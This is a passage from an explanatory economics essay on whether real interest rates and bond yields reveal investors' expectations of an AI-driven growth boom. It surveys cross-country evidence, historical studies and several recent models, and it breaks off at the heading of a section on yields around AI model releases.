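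Mehra and Prescott argued against Rietz that nuclear war must have seemed more likely before the crisis than after it, yet real interest rates had not moved as his theory predicted. Barro replied that the government would also be very likely to default on its bills in a nuclear war, so fear of one could raise or lower their yield. This is a fair answer, but then stable bond yields can't count as evidence for the theory either.

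Investors may have thought war was unlikely. Burdekin and Siklos favour this explanation and cite polls in which few Americans expected a war. But they point out that nobody could hedge against annihilation.

### Hidden fear in the yield curve

A sharp rise in long-term real yields could therefore mean that investors expect a boom, extinction or a government default. Low yields are ambiguous too. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of an AI boom raised the thirty-year yield by about 0.7 points. Suppose investors also think AI might cause a catastrophe within those thirty years that permanently reduces everyone's consumption by 40%, and that bonds would still be paid. With γ at 4, a 3% chance of this catastrophe would cancel the rise. With log utility, it would take a chance of about 30%. Chow and colleagues' two scenarios leave out this risk, which could keep yields low even if investors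 take AI very seriously.

Share prices might help distinguish fear of extinction from fear of a survivable disaster. Extinction would wipe out shares and bonds alike, so fear of it should not change the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of bonds. Fear of a survivable disaster should increase it. In Barro's model, raising the yearly probability of disaster from 1.7% to 2.5% increases the extra return from 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But nobody can observe the return that investors expect from shares, and estimating it requires forecasting profits, which depend on the same uncertain growth that bond yields were supposed to reveal.

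## Real rates and growth across many countries

A single boom can coincide with a war, a new currency or a central bank raising rates. Comparing many countries over many years averages out some of these coincidences, so it should better estimate how much real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues found a positive link between growth and real rates in recent decades, but studies that go back a century or more usually find a weak link or none.

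### Growth forecasts and real yields since the 1990s

The most direct test compares real yields with the growth that forecasters expected at the time. Chow and colleagues used ten-year forecasts for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters. For 14 countries, they measured real rates using yields on ten-year inflation-linked bonds. For the wider group, they subtracted the inflation that forecasters expected from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds.

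Some of these governments might not repay, and lenders charge for that risk. To remove it, Chow and colleagues used the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bond against default, which they had for 62 countries. If insurance costs S a year for T years, and bondholders recover a share R of their money after a default, the implied probability of default is:

P = 1 − e^(−S × T/(1 − R))

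They assumed that bondholders recover 60% after a default. Insurance that costs 1% a year for ten years then implies a 22% chance of default over the decade, or between 2 and 2.5% a year, and they subtracted this yearly probability from the yield. That adjustment seems too large, because a lender who recovers 60% expects to lose only about 1% a year. But when they subtracted the price of the insurance instead, their results stayed significant and in the same direction.

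The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose for each extra point of expected growth. In the Ramsey rule this number is 1/σ.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
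| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels. If the default adjustment always makes Brazil's real rate look two points too low, the error distorts a comparison between Brazil and Germany but not one between Brazil this year and Brazil five years ago. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. That average corresponds to a σ of about 1.9, near the top of the usual range, and is at the low end of the 0.5 to 2 range from the American boom of the 1990s.

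The estimates are less precise than their statistical significance suggests. Five-year changes measured every few months overlap heavily. Chow and colleagues corrected for correlation over time, but did not separately correct for events that affect all countries at once. When growth forecasts and real rates fall together across the rich world, a dozen countries can seem to confirm the theory independently even though they all reflect the same events.

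Other problems probably make the estimates too low. A small country open to foreign capital pays the world's interest rate, as Ireland did, so its yields should hardly respond to its own growth prospects. Random errors in measuring expected growth also bias the estimated slope towards zero.

In the comparisons of changes, growth forecasts explain only 1 to 10% of the variation in real rates. Changes in real rates therefore also reveal little about changes in growth expectations.

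None of this establishes that expected growth causes higher rates. A financial crisis, for example, can lower growth forecasts and also lower rates by driving investors into government bonds. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with data on American patents, whose value economists can estimate from the rise in a company's share price when it receives one. A wave of valuable patents should raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to monetary policy, so if real rates then rose, the growth prospects would be the likely cause. This work was unfinished in the November 2023 draft. The abstract of a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations "cause" higher long-term real rates, and attributes this finding to the international data on real rates and growth expectations.

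Halperin later gave a higher slope of "something around one" in a 2026 interview quoted by Sumner, while noting that the evidence was a correlation. With a slope of one, faster growth would not make public debt easier to repay, because a government's borrowing costs would rise as fast as its income. With a slope of 0.53, growth would gradually shrink the debt relative to the economy.

### Why longer histories show a weaker link

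James Hamilton, Ethan Harris, Jan Hatzius and Kenneth West (2016), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, studied the United States and other rich countries, using some data from the nineteenth century. They found that the link between growth and real rates was much weaker than most economists believed. Kurt Lunsford and West (2019), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, compared American real rates with more than 20 possible influences, mostly from 1890 to 2016. Rates tended to be lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, when people save most, but they were not higher when productivity grew faster. Borio and colleagues studied 19 countries since 1870 and found that the usual explanations for real rates held only in recent decades.

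Paul Schmelzing has assembled the longest record of real interest rates, which begins in the fourteenth century. He estimates that rates have fallen by between 0.006 and 0.016 percentage points a year, or between 4 and 11 points over seven hundred years. Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Schmelzing later tested whether growth could explain long-run movements in long-term rates. In a summary of this research, Klement reports no long-term link and says that, if anything, higher growth coincided with lower real rates. The founding of the Bank of England in 1694 and of the Federal Reserve in 1913 made little difference to the downward trend.

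The economist Tyler Cowen has a joking law that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think the main reason is that researchers have measured real rates badly. Historians usually estimate expected inflation from past inflation. After a year of wartime inflation, this method can make the real rate look deeply negative even if investors expect prices to be stable once the war ends.

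Such errors matter more because they aren't random. Wars often bring high inflation and fast growth at the same time. American output grew by almost a fifth in 1942, when the estimated real rate was deeply negative and the Federal Reserve was holding down bond yields. A few years like that can produce a negative relationship between growth and real rates in a century of data, though they don't show how savers respond when they expect lasting prosperity.

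The choice of interest rate matters too. Hamilton and colleagues studied the very short-term rate that the Federal Reserve controls. Monetary policy can move that rate with growth or against it over a few years, and averaging over long periods only partly solves this problem. Rogoff and colleagues avoided it by using long-term rates, but those rates also reflect default risk, which was much higher in earlier centuries. Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders' growing confidence in governments explains part of the long decline in real rates that Schmelzing found, and that people may also have become more patient.

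Historical studies also tend to use the growth that actually occurred, because no one recorded what people expected. This can hide a strong relationship between expected growth and real rates. Suppose each extra point of expected growth raises the real rate by one point. Expected growth has a standard deviation of half a point, and actual growth differs from it by unpredictable surprises with a standard deviation of one point. Regressing real rates on actual growth would then give a slope of only 0.2. Surprises may also explain why Lunsford and West found that real rates were linked to demographics but not to productivity. The number of 60-year-olds twenty years from now can be predicted from the number of 40-year-olds today, but forecasters took years to notice the productivity boom of the 1990s.

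The seven-century trend is the weakest evidence against the theory. Over those centuries, growth in output per person rose from almost nothing to between 1 and 2% a year. If each extra point of growth raised real rates by one point, rates would have risen by one or two points, but in Schmelzing's data they fell by several times that amount. Something else clearly lowered rates, but they might have fallen even further without growth.

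In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith could account for about 4 of the 4.5 percentage points by which real rates around the world fell in recent decades. Slower expected growth contributed to the later part of the fall, but changes in people's willingness to save and firms' willingness to invest mattered more. Growth can therefore affect interest rates and still be a minor reason for their movements.

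Professional forecasters do not always link growth to real interest rates. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* describes a period when private forecasters lowered their long-run forecasts for growth but not for the real short-term rate, while government forecasters and Federal Reserve officials expected slower growth to bring lower rates. If some bond investors think as the private forecasters did, news about growth will affect yields less than the Ramsey rule implies.

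### Extrapolating to 30% growth

Almost all of this evidence comes from growth below 10% a year. None of the 14 countries with inflation-linked bonds in the sample grew by 10% a year for a decade while it had them. Japan and China did have such booms, but their governments controlled interest rates. Chow and colleagues also left out cases in which forecasters revised their growth forecasts by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The published estimates therefore describe the response to very small revisions, though including the larger ones did not change the direction of the results.

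Applying the estimates to an AI boom requires assuming that each extra percentage point of growth has the same effect as the last. If investors became certain that growth would rise from 2% to 30% for the next ten years, the estimates based on changes imply that ten-year real yields would rise by 6 to 28 points. Even the low figure would push yields above the 5% maximum in the data on inflation-linked bonds. An increase in growth from 2% to 5% would add only 0.7 to 3 points, and yields move that much for many other reasons.

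Halperin is reluctant to convert yields into probabilities. When Benzell and Fradkin pressed him for numbers in *Basil Halperin*, an episode of their podcast, he said a real rate above 10% would mean growth was "going bananas". A rise of one more percentage point would leave him "pretty surprised and interested", but he would not say how much it would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI.

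### Have yields predicted growth?

Even if expected growth raises real rates, yields are a useful warning only if investors' expectations are roughly right. Chow and colleagues compared real yields at the end of each year with economic growth over the next ten, fifteen and twenty years. The ten-year comparison covered the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher yields were generally followed by faster growth.

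The relationship looks stronger than it is because the periods overlap. Growth from 2000 to 2010 and growth from 2001 to 2011, for example, share nine years. By 2022 the data allowed about 80 comparisons of yields with growth over the next ten years, but these covered only about ten separate decades across the four countries. For growth over twenty years, the data contained only one full period without overlap for Britain and one for the United States.

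Yields and growth also both tended to fall over these decades, and two falling series will be correlated even if they fall for different reasons. For example, if ageing reduced growth by shrinking the workforce and reduced yields by making people save more, yields would have predicted growth even if investors had not foreseen any change in technology. A better test would be whether yields rose before growth did. Chow and colleagues did not run that test, and in the American boom of the 1990s real yields rose mostly after productivity had accelerated.

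Chow and colleagues also compared ordinary ten-year yields with later growth in nominal GDP (output in current prices) for 39 countries since 1954. This relationship was positive too, but inflation raises both yields and nominal growth, so the two could be related even if real rates and real growth were not. They accept that this evidence is much weaker.

Their simplest statistical fit forecasts annual growth over the next decade of 2.6% for the United States, where the ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%. They warn that forecasting this way takes the numbers "far too seriously". The two forecasts imply that each extra percentage point on the yield goes with about one extra point of later growth, so a forecast of 30% growth would require a real yield of about 28%.

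Growth accelerations are hard to foresee even with good economic data. In *Growth Accelerations*, Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik (2005) searched many countries' records since the 1950s for periods when growth in output per person rose by at least two percentage points, reached at least 3.5% a year and stayed high for eight years. They found more than 80 cases, after excluding simple recoveries by requiring output to end up above its earlier peak. Accelerations were more likely after a change of political regime, and those that followed economic reforms tended to last. But most reforms did not lead to an acceleration, and the usual explanations for growth failed to predict the vast majority of accelerations.

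Hausmann and colleagues did not examine asset prices, and many of these countries had no free bond market, so investors might have had information that was not in the economic statistics. But if trade, investment, politics and reforms gave little warning of an acceleration, it is not obvious what other information a bond trader in London or New York could have used.

The term spread has a better forecasting record, but it forecasts recessions. In *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin (1996) used the gap between ten-year and three-month US yields to estimate the chance of a recession a year later. The estimated chance was about 5% when the ten-year yield was 1.2 percentage points higher, and about 50% when it was 0.8 points lower. The signal has given false alarms. Two-year yields stayed above ten-year yields for most of the period from mid-2022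 to mid-2024, and no recession began in those two years.

This works mainly because of monetary policy. When the central bank raises short-term rates to slow the economy, investors expect it to cut them again later, so long yields rise less than short ones. Estrella and Gikas Hardouvelis found in 1991 that the spread also helped predict American growth up to about four years ahead. Later research found that the spread had predicted growth less well since the 1980s, though its link with recessions had held up better.

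A lasting rise in growth may not change the spread between ten-year and two-year yields. If investors learn that growth will be one point higher from now on, and σ is 1, real yields rise by one point at every maturity. The spread widens only if they expect the increase to begin later. If it began in five years, ten-year yields would rise by half a point and two-year yields would not move. The Federal Reserve's rate cuts after the boom of the 1990s widened the spread by far more than half a point.

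### Could investors who were right move the price?

If a few investors correctly foresee an AI boom, they can profit by short selling bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later, at a lower price if yields have risen. The 2023 essay gave the example of a fund that holds long-term American inflation-linked bonds. The fund's price falls by about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise. By that rule, a three-point rise would cut the price by 60%, although the rule exaggerates large falls. The same rise would cut the price of a single payment due in twenty years by about 45%.

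The same sensitivity makes it dangerous to bet too early. An investor who sells $100,000 of the fund short loses more than $20,000 if yields first fall by one point. The broker then demands more cash (a margin call) and closes the position if the investor cannot pay. Ten-year real yields in the United States fell from more than 4% in early 2000 to below −1% in March 2022. Someone who bet against these bonds throughout those two decades would have lost money, even if AI was about to transform the economy. The bet can also lose money when yields stay the same. If the bonds pay one percentage point more than the investor earns on cash, it loses about 1% of its value each year.

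Professional traders rarely have that much time. One reader of the essay said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street uses the firm's money for interest rate bets that might take years to pay off. A trader who wanted to make such bets would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Fund managers who lose money for three years may lose their clients before anyone knows whether they were right.

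Chow and colleagues acknowledge the danger of margin calls, but the bet can pay off before AI arrives if enough other investors come to expect a boom. On March 31, 2026, Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the American thirty-year real yield was 2.75%, up from 1.6% when he and his co-authors were finishing their essay. A bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds would have gained about a fifth over those three years, before costs. But Halperin thought monetary policy had probably caused the rise in yields since the pandemic, so the gain would not show that investors had come to expect transformative AI.

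Another reader doubted that a profit so close to the event would attract many people. A fortune is less appealing with only three years of normal life left to enjoy it, and in a boom it would matter less to people who were already becoming rich. Chow and colleagues reply that the fear of a sudden catastrophe before any payout requires two strong assumptions. AI would have to take over almost overnight, and financial markets would have to fail to anticipate it until it happened.

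Benzell and Fradkin asked Halperin whether every investor needed to believe in a boom for yields to rise. He answered that prices are roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps also by willingness to take risk. In the earlier example of a possible boom in fifteen years, if investors with 5% of all wealth are certain it is coming and everyone else is certain it is not, the thirty-year yield rises by only 0.17 points. If the believers hold half of all wealth, it rises by 2.3 points. A small group of well-informed people in San Francisco could therefore be right, and bet accordingly, without having much effect on yields.

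In markets with frequent results, people who are right become richer and gain influence over prices. A trader who predicts company profits well can prove it every quarter. Transformative AI would arrive only once, so investors who understood it would have no track record to attract money. This seems a better reason to doubt the market's forecast than the claim that traders have never heard of AI, since, as another reader pointed out, traders have a strong incentive to look for important probabilities they have been ignoring.

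The readers also argued about how quickly markets reacted to COVID-19. Some recalled preparing for a pandemic in early February 2020, while American share prices began to collapse only around February 20. One replied that the fall began just as the virus was spreading within several countries outside China. Another remembered a mid-January forecasting contest in which only one participant gave the virus a better than even chance of killing 10,000 people. On either account investors were at most a few weeks late, but they were reacting to a familiar kind of danger, which they could track in daily case counts.

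Fradkin objected that yields might give a late warning even in an efficient market. Companies would probably be spending 5 or 10% of GDP on data centres and power plants before most investors expected 30% growth, and that spending would show up in ordinary economic statistics. Halperin answered that interest rates depend on expectations, so they can rise before anyone builds the data centres, while wages would change only once the technology existed.

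A market that paid out according to future growth would avoid many of these difficulties. The 2023 essay suggested bonds whose payments rise with GDP, or contracts that pay if growth passes a certain level. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that he regularly looked for a long-term market of this kind but had not found one. Metaculus and Manifold publish forecasts of AI progress, but he did not count them as prediction markets because their users have no real money at stake. The best he knew of was a market on the betting exchange Kalshi about whether AI would, by 2030, pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human. A market on GDP growth in 2045 would measure growth expectations more directly than an ordinary bond does, but its traders would also wait a long time to be paid.

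## How inequality, new goods and saving by the rich could change the signal

Estimates from past growth accelerations apply to AI only if the people who buy bonds would share in the boom. Earlier machines eventually raised most workers' wages, but AI that replaced workers could make a country much richer and most of its people poorer. The Ramsey rule can't capture this because it describes one typical household. Several recent economic models cover this and other ways an AI boom could leave safe interest rates low. They have drawn more attention partly because US bond yields have tended to fall around releases of new AI models, as Andrews and Farboodi found.

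### Workers who own no shares

In Maresca's 2026 model, AI does most human work and growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

In Maresca's account, quoted in Blockworks' newsletter article *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on their wages and have no access to risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They put these savings into bonds, which pushes the safe rate down.

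A worker with log utility and 1% impatience, whose consumption normally grows by 2% a year, would be content to lend at 3%. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the worker loses the job to AI and consumes 40% less, the acceptable rate drops to about −0.3%. The job loss is a survivable disaster for the worker, even if the same event makes the country richer. A shareholder who is sure of 11% growth in consumption would want 12%.

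Shareholders should therefore want to borrow from workers at a zero interest rate, which would push the rate back up. The rate can stay low only if something stops them from borrowing. Lenders may refuse to lend more, or shareholders may find more debt too dangerous, because borrowing to buy shares magnifies losses as well as gains. An equity premium of 20% is a large reward for taking that risk.

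Maresca finds that yields at every maturity fall only slightly, even with rapid AI adoption. The term spread would therefore hardly change, and the bond market would show almost no sign of that adoption.

The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that workers don't invest in the stock market. More than half of American families own some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, although the richest tenth own most of the shares. A worker who fears automation can buy an index fund instead of a bond.

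There is also little sign that Americans have started saving out of fear. The Minneapolis Fed (2026) reports that the personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI came to public attention and is near historic lows. It attributes some current spending to the 80% rise in the stock market between November 2022 and late July 2026. It quotes an estimate that people spend about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth, so a family whose shares rose from $100,000 to $180,000 would spend about $2,400 more. But the national saving rate combines everyone's behaviour, so wealthy shareholders could be spending more while anxious workers save more. The low rate is therefore only moderate evidence against Maresca's mechanism.

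### AI shares as insurance

Workers who can buy shares may want those of AI companies as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's specification.) The dividends of AI companies more than triple, while those of other companies grow by a fifth, so AI shares pay off when the household needs money.

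If the yearly chance of such an advance is 0.1%, AI shares cost 10.4 times their dividends and other shares 9.8 times. At 1%, the multiples are 26.5 and 13.3. A high price for AI shares can therefore reflect fear of AI as well as hope. The chance of extinction weakens this effect, because insurance only helps investors who survive. If the yearly chance were 1% and a fifth of these advances killed everyone, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as others relative to dividends, instead of twice as much.

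The equations in Chen's model imply that a 1% yearly chance of the advance, without extinction, lowers the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points, though Chen does not calculate that rate. Because the chance is the same every year, it lowers yields at all maturities equally.

The model assumes that households can't buy the most valuable AI assets, such as founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet. If they could, they would be fully insured and most of the difference in share prices would disappear. As evidence, Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. But as Chen acknowledges, part of that gap reflects faster earnings growth, which has nothing to do with insurance.

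Governments could also provide the insurance. In a more extreme version, output rises tenfold while the household's share falls to a twentieth of its old level, so its consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times its old consumption, even if waste used up more than a quarter of the revenue. Workers who expected such a transfer would have no reason to accept a return of zero, in Chen's model or in Maresca's. But they would have to trust a policy that nobody has designed. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that there was surprisingly little research on how to redistribute the gains from AI.

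### The race to own AI

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) started from much the same fear but reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's model, AI takes over all human labour when it arrives, and growth jumps to 30%. The income that workers used to earn then goes to households in proportion to the capital they own on the day AI arrives. Since the total amount of AI labour is fixed, one household can get more only if another gets less.

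The table compares interest rates in the first year of the model under this competition with those in a case where every household receives the same amount of AI labour, whatever its wealth. The probabilities of AI's arrival come from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, and from Metaculus.

| Forecast | Competition | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate | Thirty-year minus one-year |
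|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% | 4.2 |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% | 2.4 |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% | 2.6 |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% | −3.9 |

Competition raises short rates more than long ones. Under the Metaculus forecast, which gives AI a higher chance of arriving soon, the yield curve inverts. Someone waiting for the term spread to widen would read the inversion as a warning of recession.

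These interest rates are far above the rental rate on capital, which is what firms pay to use a machine or building, minus wear. Normally the two rates match, because nobody would lend at 3% if buying a machine earned 5%. In Maresca's model, capital also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour.

Suppose every household has $500,000 of capital and earns $50,000 a year in wages. One household buys another $5,000 of capital, so it has 1% more than the rest. If AI arrives next year, that household will also receive 1% more AI labour, or an extra $500 a year that grows with the economy for ever. With log utility and 1% impatience, this income is worth about $49,500 to the household, provided that AI's arrival doesn't immediately change how much the household spends. A 1% chance of getting the income is therefore worth $495, almost 10% of the $5,000. If capital also earns a rent of 3%, the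 household will lend money only at an interest rate of about 13% or more.

Because every household reasons this way, they all save heavily and none gains an advantage. The extra capital drives down the rent that capital earns, but interest rates stay high because lending still means giving up a chance at AI income. Households initially save around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the competition for AI income, they initially run down their capital to spend more than the economy produces.

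The result depends on the rule that capital, but not bonds, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. If bonds counted equally, lending would bring the same advantage as owning capital. The gap between the returns on bonds and capital would vanish, and the rush to save would push both returns down. The rule makes some sense because a bondholder who waited until AI arrived to buy AI shares would probably find them very expensive. But the model treats all capital alike, and it is less clear why owning a warehouse should bring a larger share of AI income than owning a government bond.

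Maresca's two papers differ mainly in what frightened people can buy. In the 2025 paper everyone can buy capital, so people will lend only if the interest rate makes up for falling behind others in owning capital. In the 2026 paper workers can buy only safe assets, so they accept almost any return. Maresca writes that the papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", in a passage quoted by Blockworks. Real economies are somewhere in between, with some people rushing to buy shares and others hoarding cash. The two effects could cancel out and leave yields unchanged.

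One-year real rates in 2026 were far below 10%, so either few people expected their wealth to determine their share of AI income, or those who did hadn't acted on that expectation.

### When the winners save

In February 2026 a widely read essay by the research firm Citrini imagined a collapse in spending after AI replaced office workers. Output would keep rising while wages disappeared, which the essay called "ghost GDP". Halperin was not convinced, because income that workers lose has to go to somebody else. If it goes to the owners of AI, the effect on interest rates depends on what they do with it.

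Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that they save much of it. In the model, workers spend all their wages, while owners of capital enjoy being wealthy as well as consuming. The interest rate is then:

r = ρ + g − θc

Here g is the growth rate of owners' consumption, c is its level, and θ measures how much owners value wealth for its own sake. The first two terms are the Ramsey rule with σ = 1. The third term lowers the rate as owners become richer. Once growth has stopped, the rate equals ρ/(1 + θW), where W is owners' wealth. If ρ is 3% and θW is 0.5, the rate is 2%. If wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.5%.

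However, interest rates rise before they fall. Caballero's boom begins when investors become too optimistic about AI. Share prices rise, firms build data centres, and owners postpone consumption to pay for them. The interest rate is higher during this phase. When results disappoint, share prices drop back. If firms have built enough capital by then, the capital remains, wages are higher, and the interest rate is permanently lower. If investors lose their optimism too soon, the economy returns to where it started.

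As in China, income shifts towards people who save more of it. But growth in Caballero's model stops once the new capital is in place, so the model describes low interest rates after a boom, not during one. If owners' consumption kept growing by 30% a year, that growth would add 30 percentage points to the interest rate in the formula, and owners' love of wealth would have to be extremely strong to offset it.

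An investor who foresaw this sequence would expect high rates for several years and low rates afterwards. Short yields would therefore rise more than long ones, and a very long bond might yield less than before the boom.

### Safer government debt

Faster growth also makes it easier for a government to pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post by Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig, uses Congressional Budget Office estimates to measure this effect. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would collect $572 billion less in revenue but spend only $43 billion less on programmes such as pensions and medical care. Faster growth would raise revenue much more than spending, because tax revenue rises with incomes while the number of people who turn 65 stays the same.

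Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt. With an extra half a percentage point, the debt would be about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%. The calculation assumes that real interest rates rise roughly one-for-one with growth in the long run. Without that rise in rates, the gain from 0.1 points would be $2.5 trillion.

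The post puts the resulting fall in yields at about 0.7 percentage points in one place and 1.01 in another. It divides the larger figure into 0.39 points from lower expected inflation, 0.44 from a lower term premium and 0.17 from a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up to hold Treasury bonds because they are safe and easy to sell. Yields on inflation-linked bonds should fall by less, because lower expected inflation would not reduce them. Even so, a fall of 0.7 points would hide the entire effect of a 20% chance of explosive growth in the earlier example.

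However, a bond never pays more than it promises, so better public finances can raise its price only by removing doubts about whether the government will repay it in full and in money that has kept its value. Investors do seem to have such doubts. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that the premium investors will pay for the safety of Treasury bonds has eroded, although the Federal Reserve and financial regulators still treat the bonds as safe. Once the doubts are gone, any further increase in expected growth should push yields up. This mechanism could hide a modest boom, but it could not hold yields down if investors were sure of 30% growth.

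Extra tax revenue from AI would lower yields only if Congress didn't spend it or cut taxes. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. Revenue would also rise less if AI moved income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes more lightly. The inequality that lowers yields in Maresca's 2026 model would therefore weaken the downward effect of tax revenue on yields.

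### New goods and keeping up with others

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), doubts that an extra dollar must matter less in a richer future, because growth also brings better products. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI improved products enough without raising their prices, Decker argues, a dollar would bring more enjoyment in the future than it does now, so people would save more and interest rates would fall.

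Better quality alone doesn't guarantee this. If every product becomes twice as good at the same price, a dollar buys twice as much quality, but people also already have twice as much. With log utility the two effects cancel, and the value of a dollar stays the same. It rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1.

The prospect of entirely new goods is a stronger reason why people might save more. Someone who expects a $1 million treatment for ageing to go on sale in ten years has good reason to save now, even if their income is about to soar. But new goods would have to be extremely valuable to offset the effect of explosive growth. After ten years of 30% growth, people would spend almost fourteen times as much as before. With log utility, new goods would then have to make an extra dollar almost fourteen times as valuable as it would otherwise be for it to match the value of an extra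 dollar today.

Past growth also brought new goods, such as antibiotics, air travel and the internet. Estimates from recent decades, in which real rates rose about half a point for each extra point of expected growth, already include any effect these goods had. The effect Decker describes could reverse that relationship only if AI produces many more valuable new goods for each point of growth than earlier technologies did.

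If people compare their spending with everyone else's, the real interest rate changes less than one might expect. When others spend 30% more next year, a dollar will buy less status then, so a dollar saved for next year is still worth less than a dollar today. If well-being depends on the ratio of people's own spending to the average, the interest rate follows the same formula as for the habits discussed in connection with China, with other people's spending in place of one's own past spending. At 30% growth and σ at 0.5, the strongest concern for relative consumption lowers the real rate from 61% to 31%. With log utility, it has no effect. If people care about the gap in spending instead of the ratio, and average spending grows as fast as their own, the ordinary Ramsey rule still holds.

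Competition for status based on wealth could lower rates. People who want to be richer than their neighbours, and not just to spend more, save more as they prosper, as Caballero's owners do.

### Halperin's simpler explanation

None of these mechanisms is needed to explain low rates if investors don't expect a boom, which was the explanation Halperin gave the Mercatus Center in March 2026. People in San Francisco were committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that another industrial revolution was close. Investors in financial markets did not seem to share that belief with any confidence. Halperin considered market prices fairly good forecasts, but did not think a sudden correction was inevitable for either side. AI companies could make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s, even if 30% growth was decades away or never came.

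Halperin also thought that borrowing for AI was probably already raising rates a little. Meta, for example, had sold about $27 billion of bonds to build data centres. This demand for capital is part of the usual argument for higher rates, and it works against the mechanisms that lower them.

Maresca's 2026 paper challenges Halperin's view that growth above 10% would certainly push rates up a lot. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter (2026) offer a less extreme reason for doubt. They infer from industry forecasts and large technology companies' AI spending that long-run growth will average about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the equity premium rises by about three. With σ at 1, as in their model, the safe rate would rise by five points if growth were certain to increase from 2% to 7%, and precautionary saving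 explains the difference. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that the model's most dramatic scenarios require further productivity booms in two years, each with a 50% chance, and that the model leaves out the harm AI might do.

Halperin's explanation still fits bond yields of 2 to 3% most easily, because each alternative needs a special assumption about who owns shares, how the rich behave or what AI will produce. But the alternatives weaken the inference from low yields, especially for booms with 5 to 10% growth. For growth of 30%, only Maresca's excluded workers and Decker's new goods seem able to keep safe rates low for long, and Maresca's calculation stops at 11%.

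The table compares what an observer would see under each mechanism. Maresca's two papers calculate yields at several maturities. The other entries for the term spread and several of those for share prices are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Safe real rate | Share prices | Term spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boom (Ramsey rule) | Rises, by 28 points if 30% growth is certain and σ is 1 | Rise or fall, depending on σ | Widens if the boom is distant |
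| Workers without shares (Maresca 2026) | Falls to near zero | Unclear, because profits grow but investors want a much higher return | Hardly changes |
| AI shares as insurance (Chen) | Falls by about 2.4 points for a 1% yearly risk | AI shares up to twice as expensive as others relative to dividends | No change |
| Race to own AI (Maresca 2025) | One-year rate rises to 10–16% | Rise relative to profits | Narrower than without the race, possibly negative |
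| Saving by the winners (Caballero) | Rises during the boom, then settles below its old level | Rise, then drop back | Narrows |
| Safer public finances (Kung and Paron) | Rises, but Treasury yields fall | As in an ordinary boom | Narrows as the term premium falls |
| New goods (Decker) | Falls if the goods are valuable enough | Rise if rates fall | Narrows if the goods are distant |
| Relative consumption | Rises, by 28 points instead of 56 if 30% growth is certain, σ is 0.5 and the concern is strongest | Little change | Widens if the boom is distant |
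| Uncertain size of the boom (Wachter and Wachter) | Rises by about half a point | Unclear, because the equity premium rises by three points | Widens less than in an ordinary boom |

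## Bond yields around AI model releases, 2022 to 2025

We can't tell from the level of bond yields whether one of these mechanisms is at work or investors don't expect a boom. Changes around AI news are more informative, because slow influences such as ageing hardly change within a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi therefore examined how American yields moved around the release of new AI models. Yields fell, mainly around releases after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner.

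### Thirty release dates

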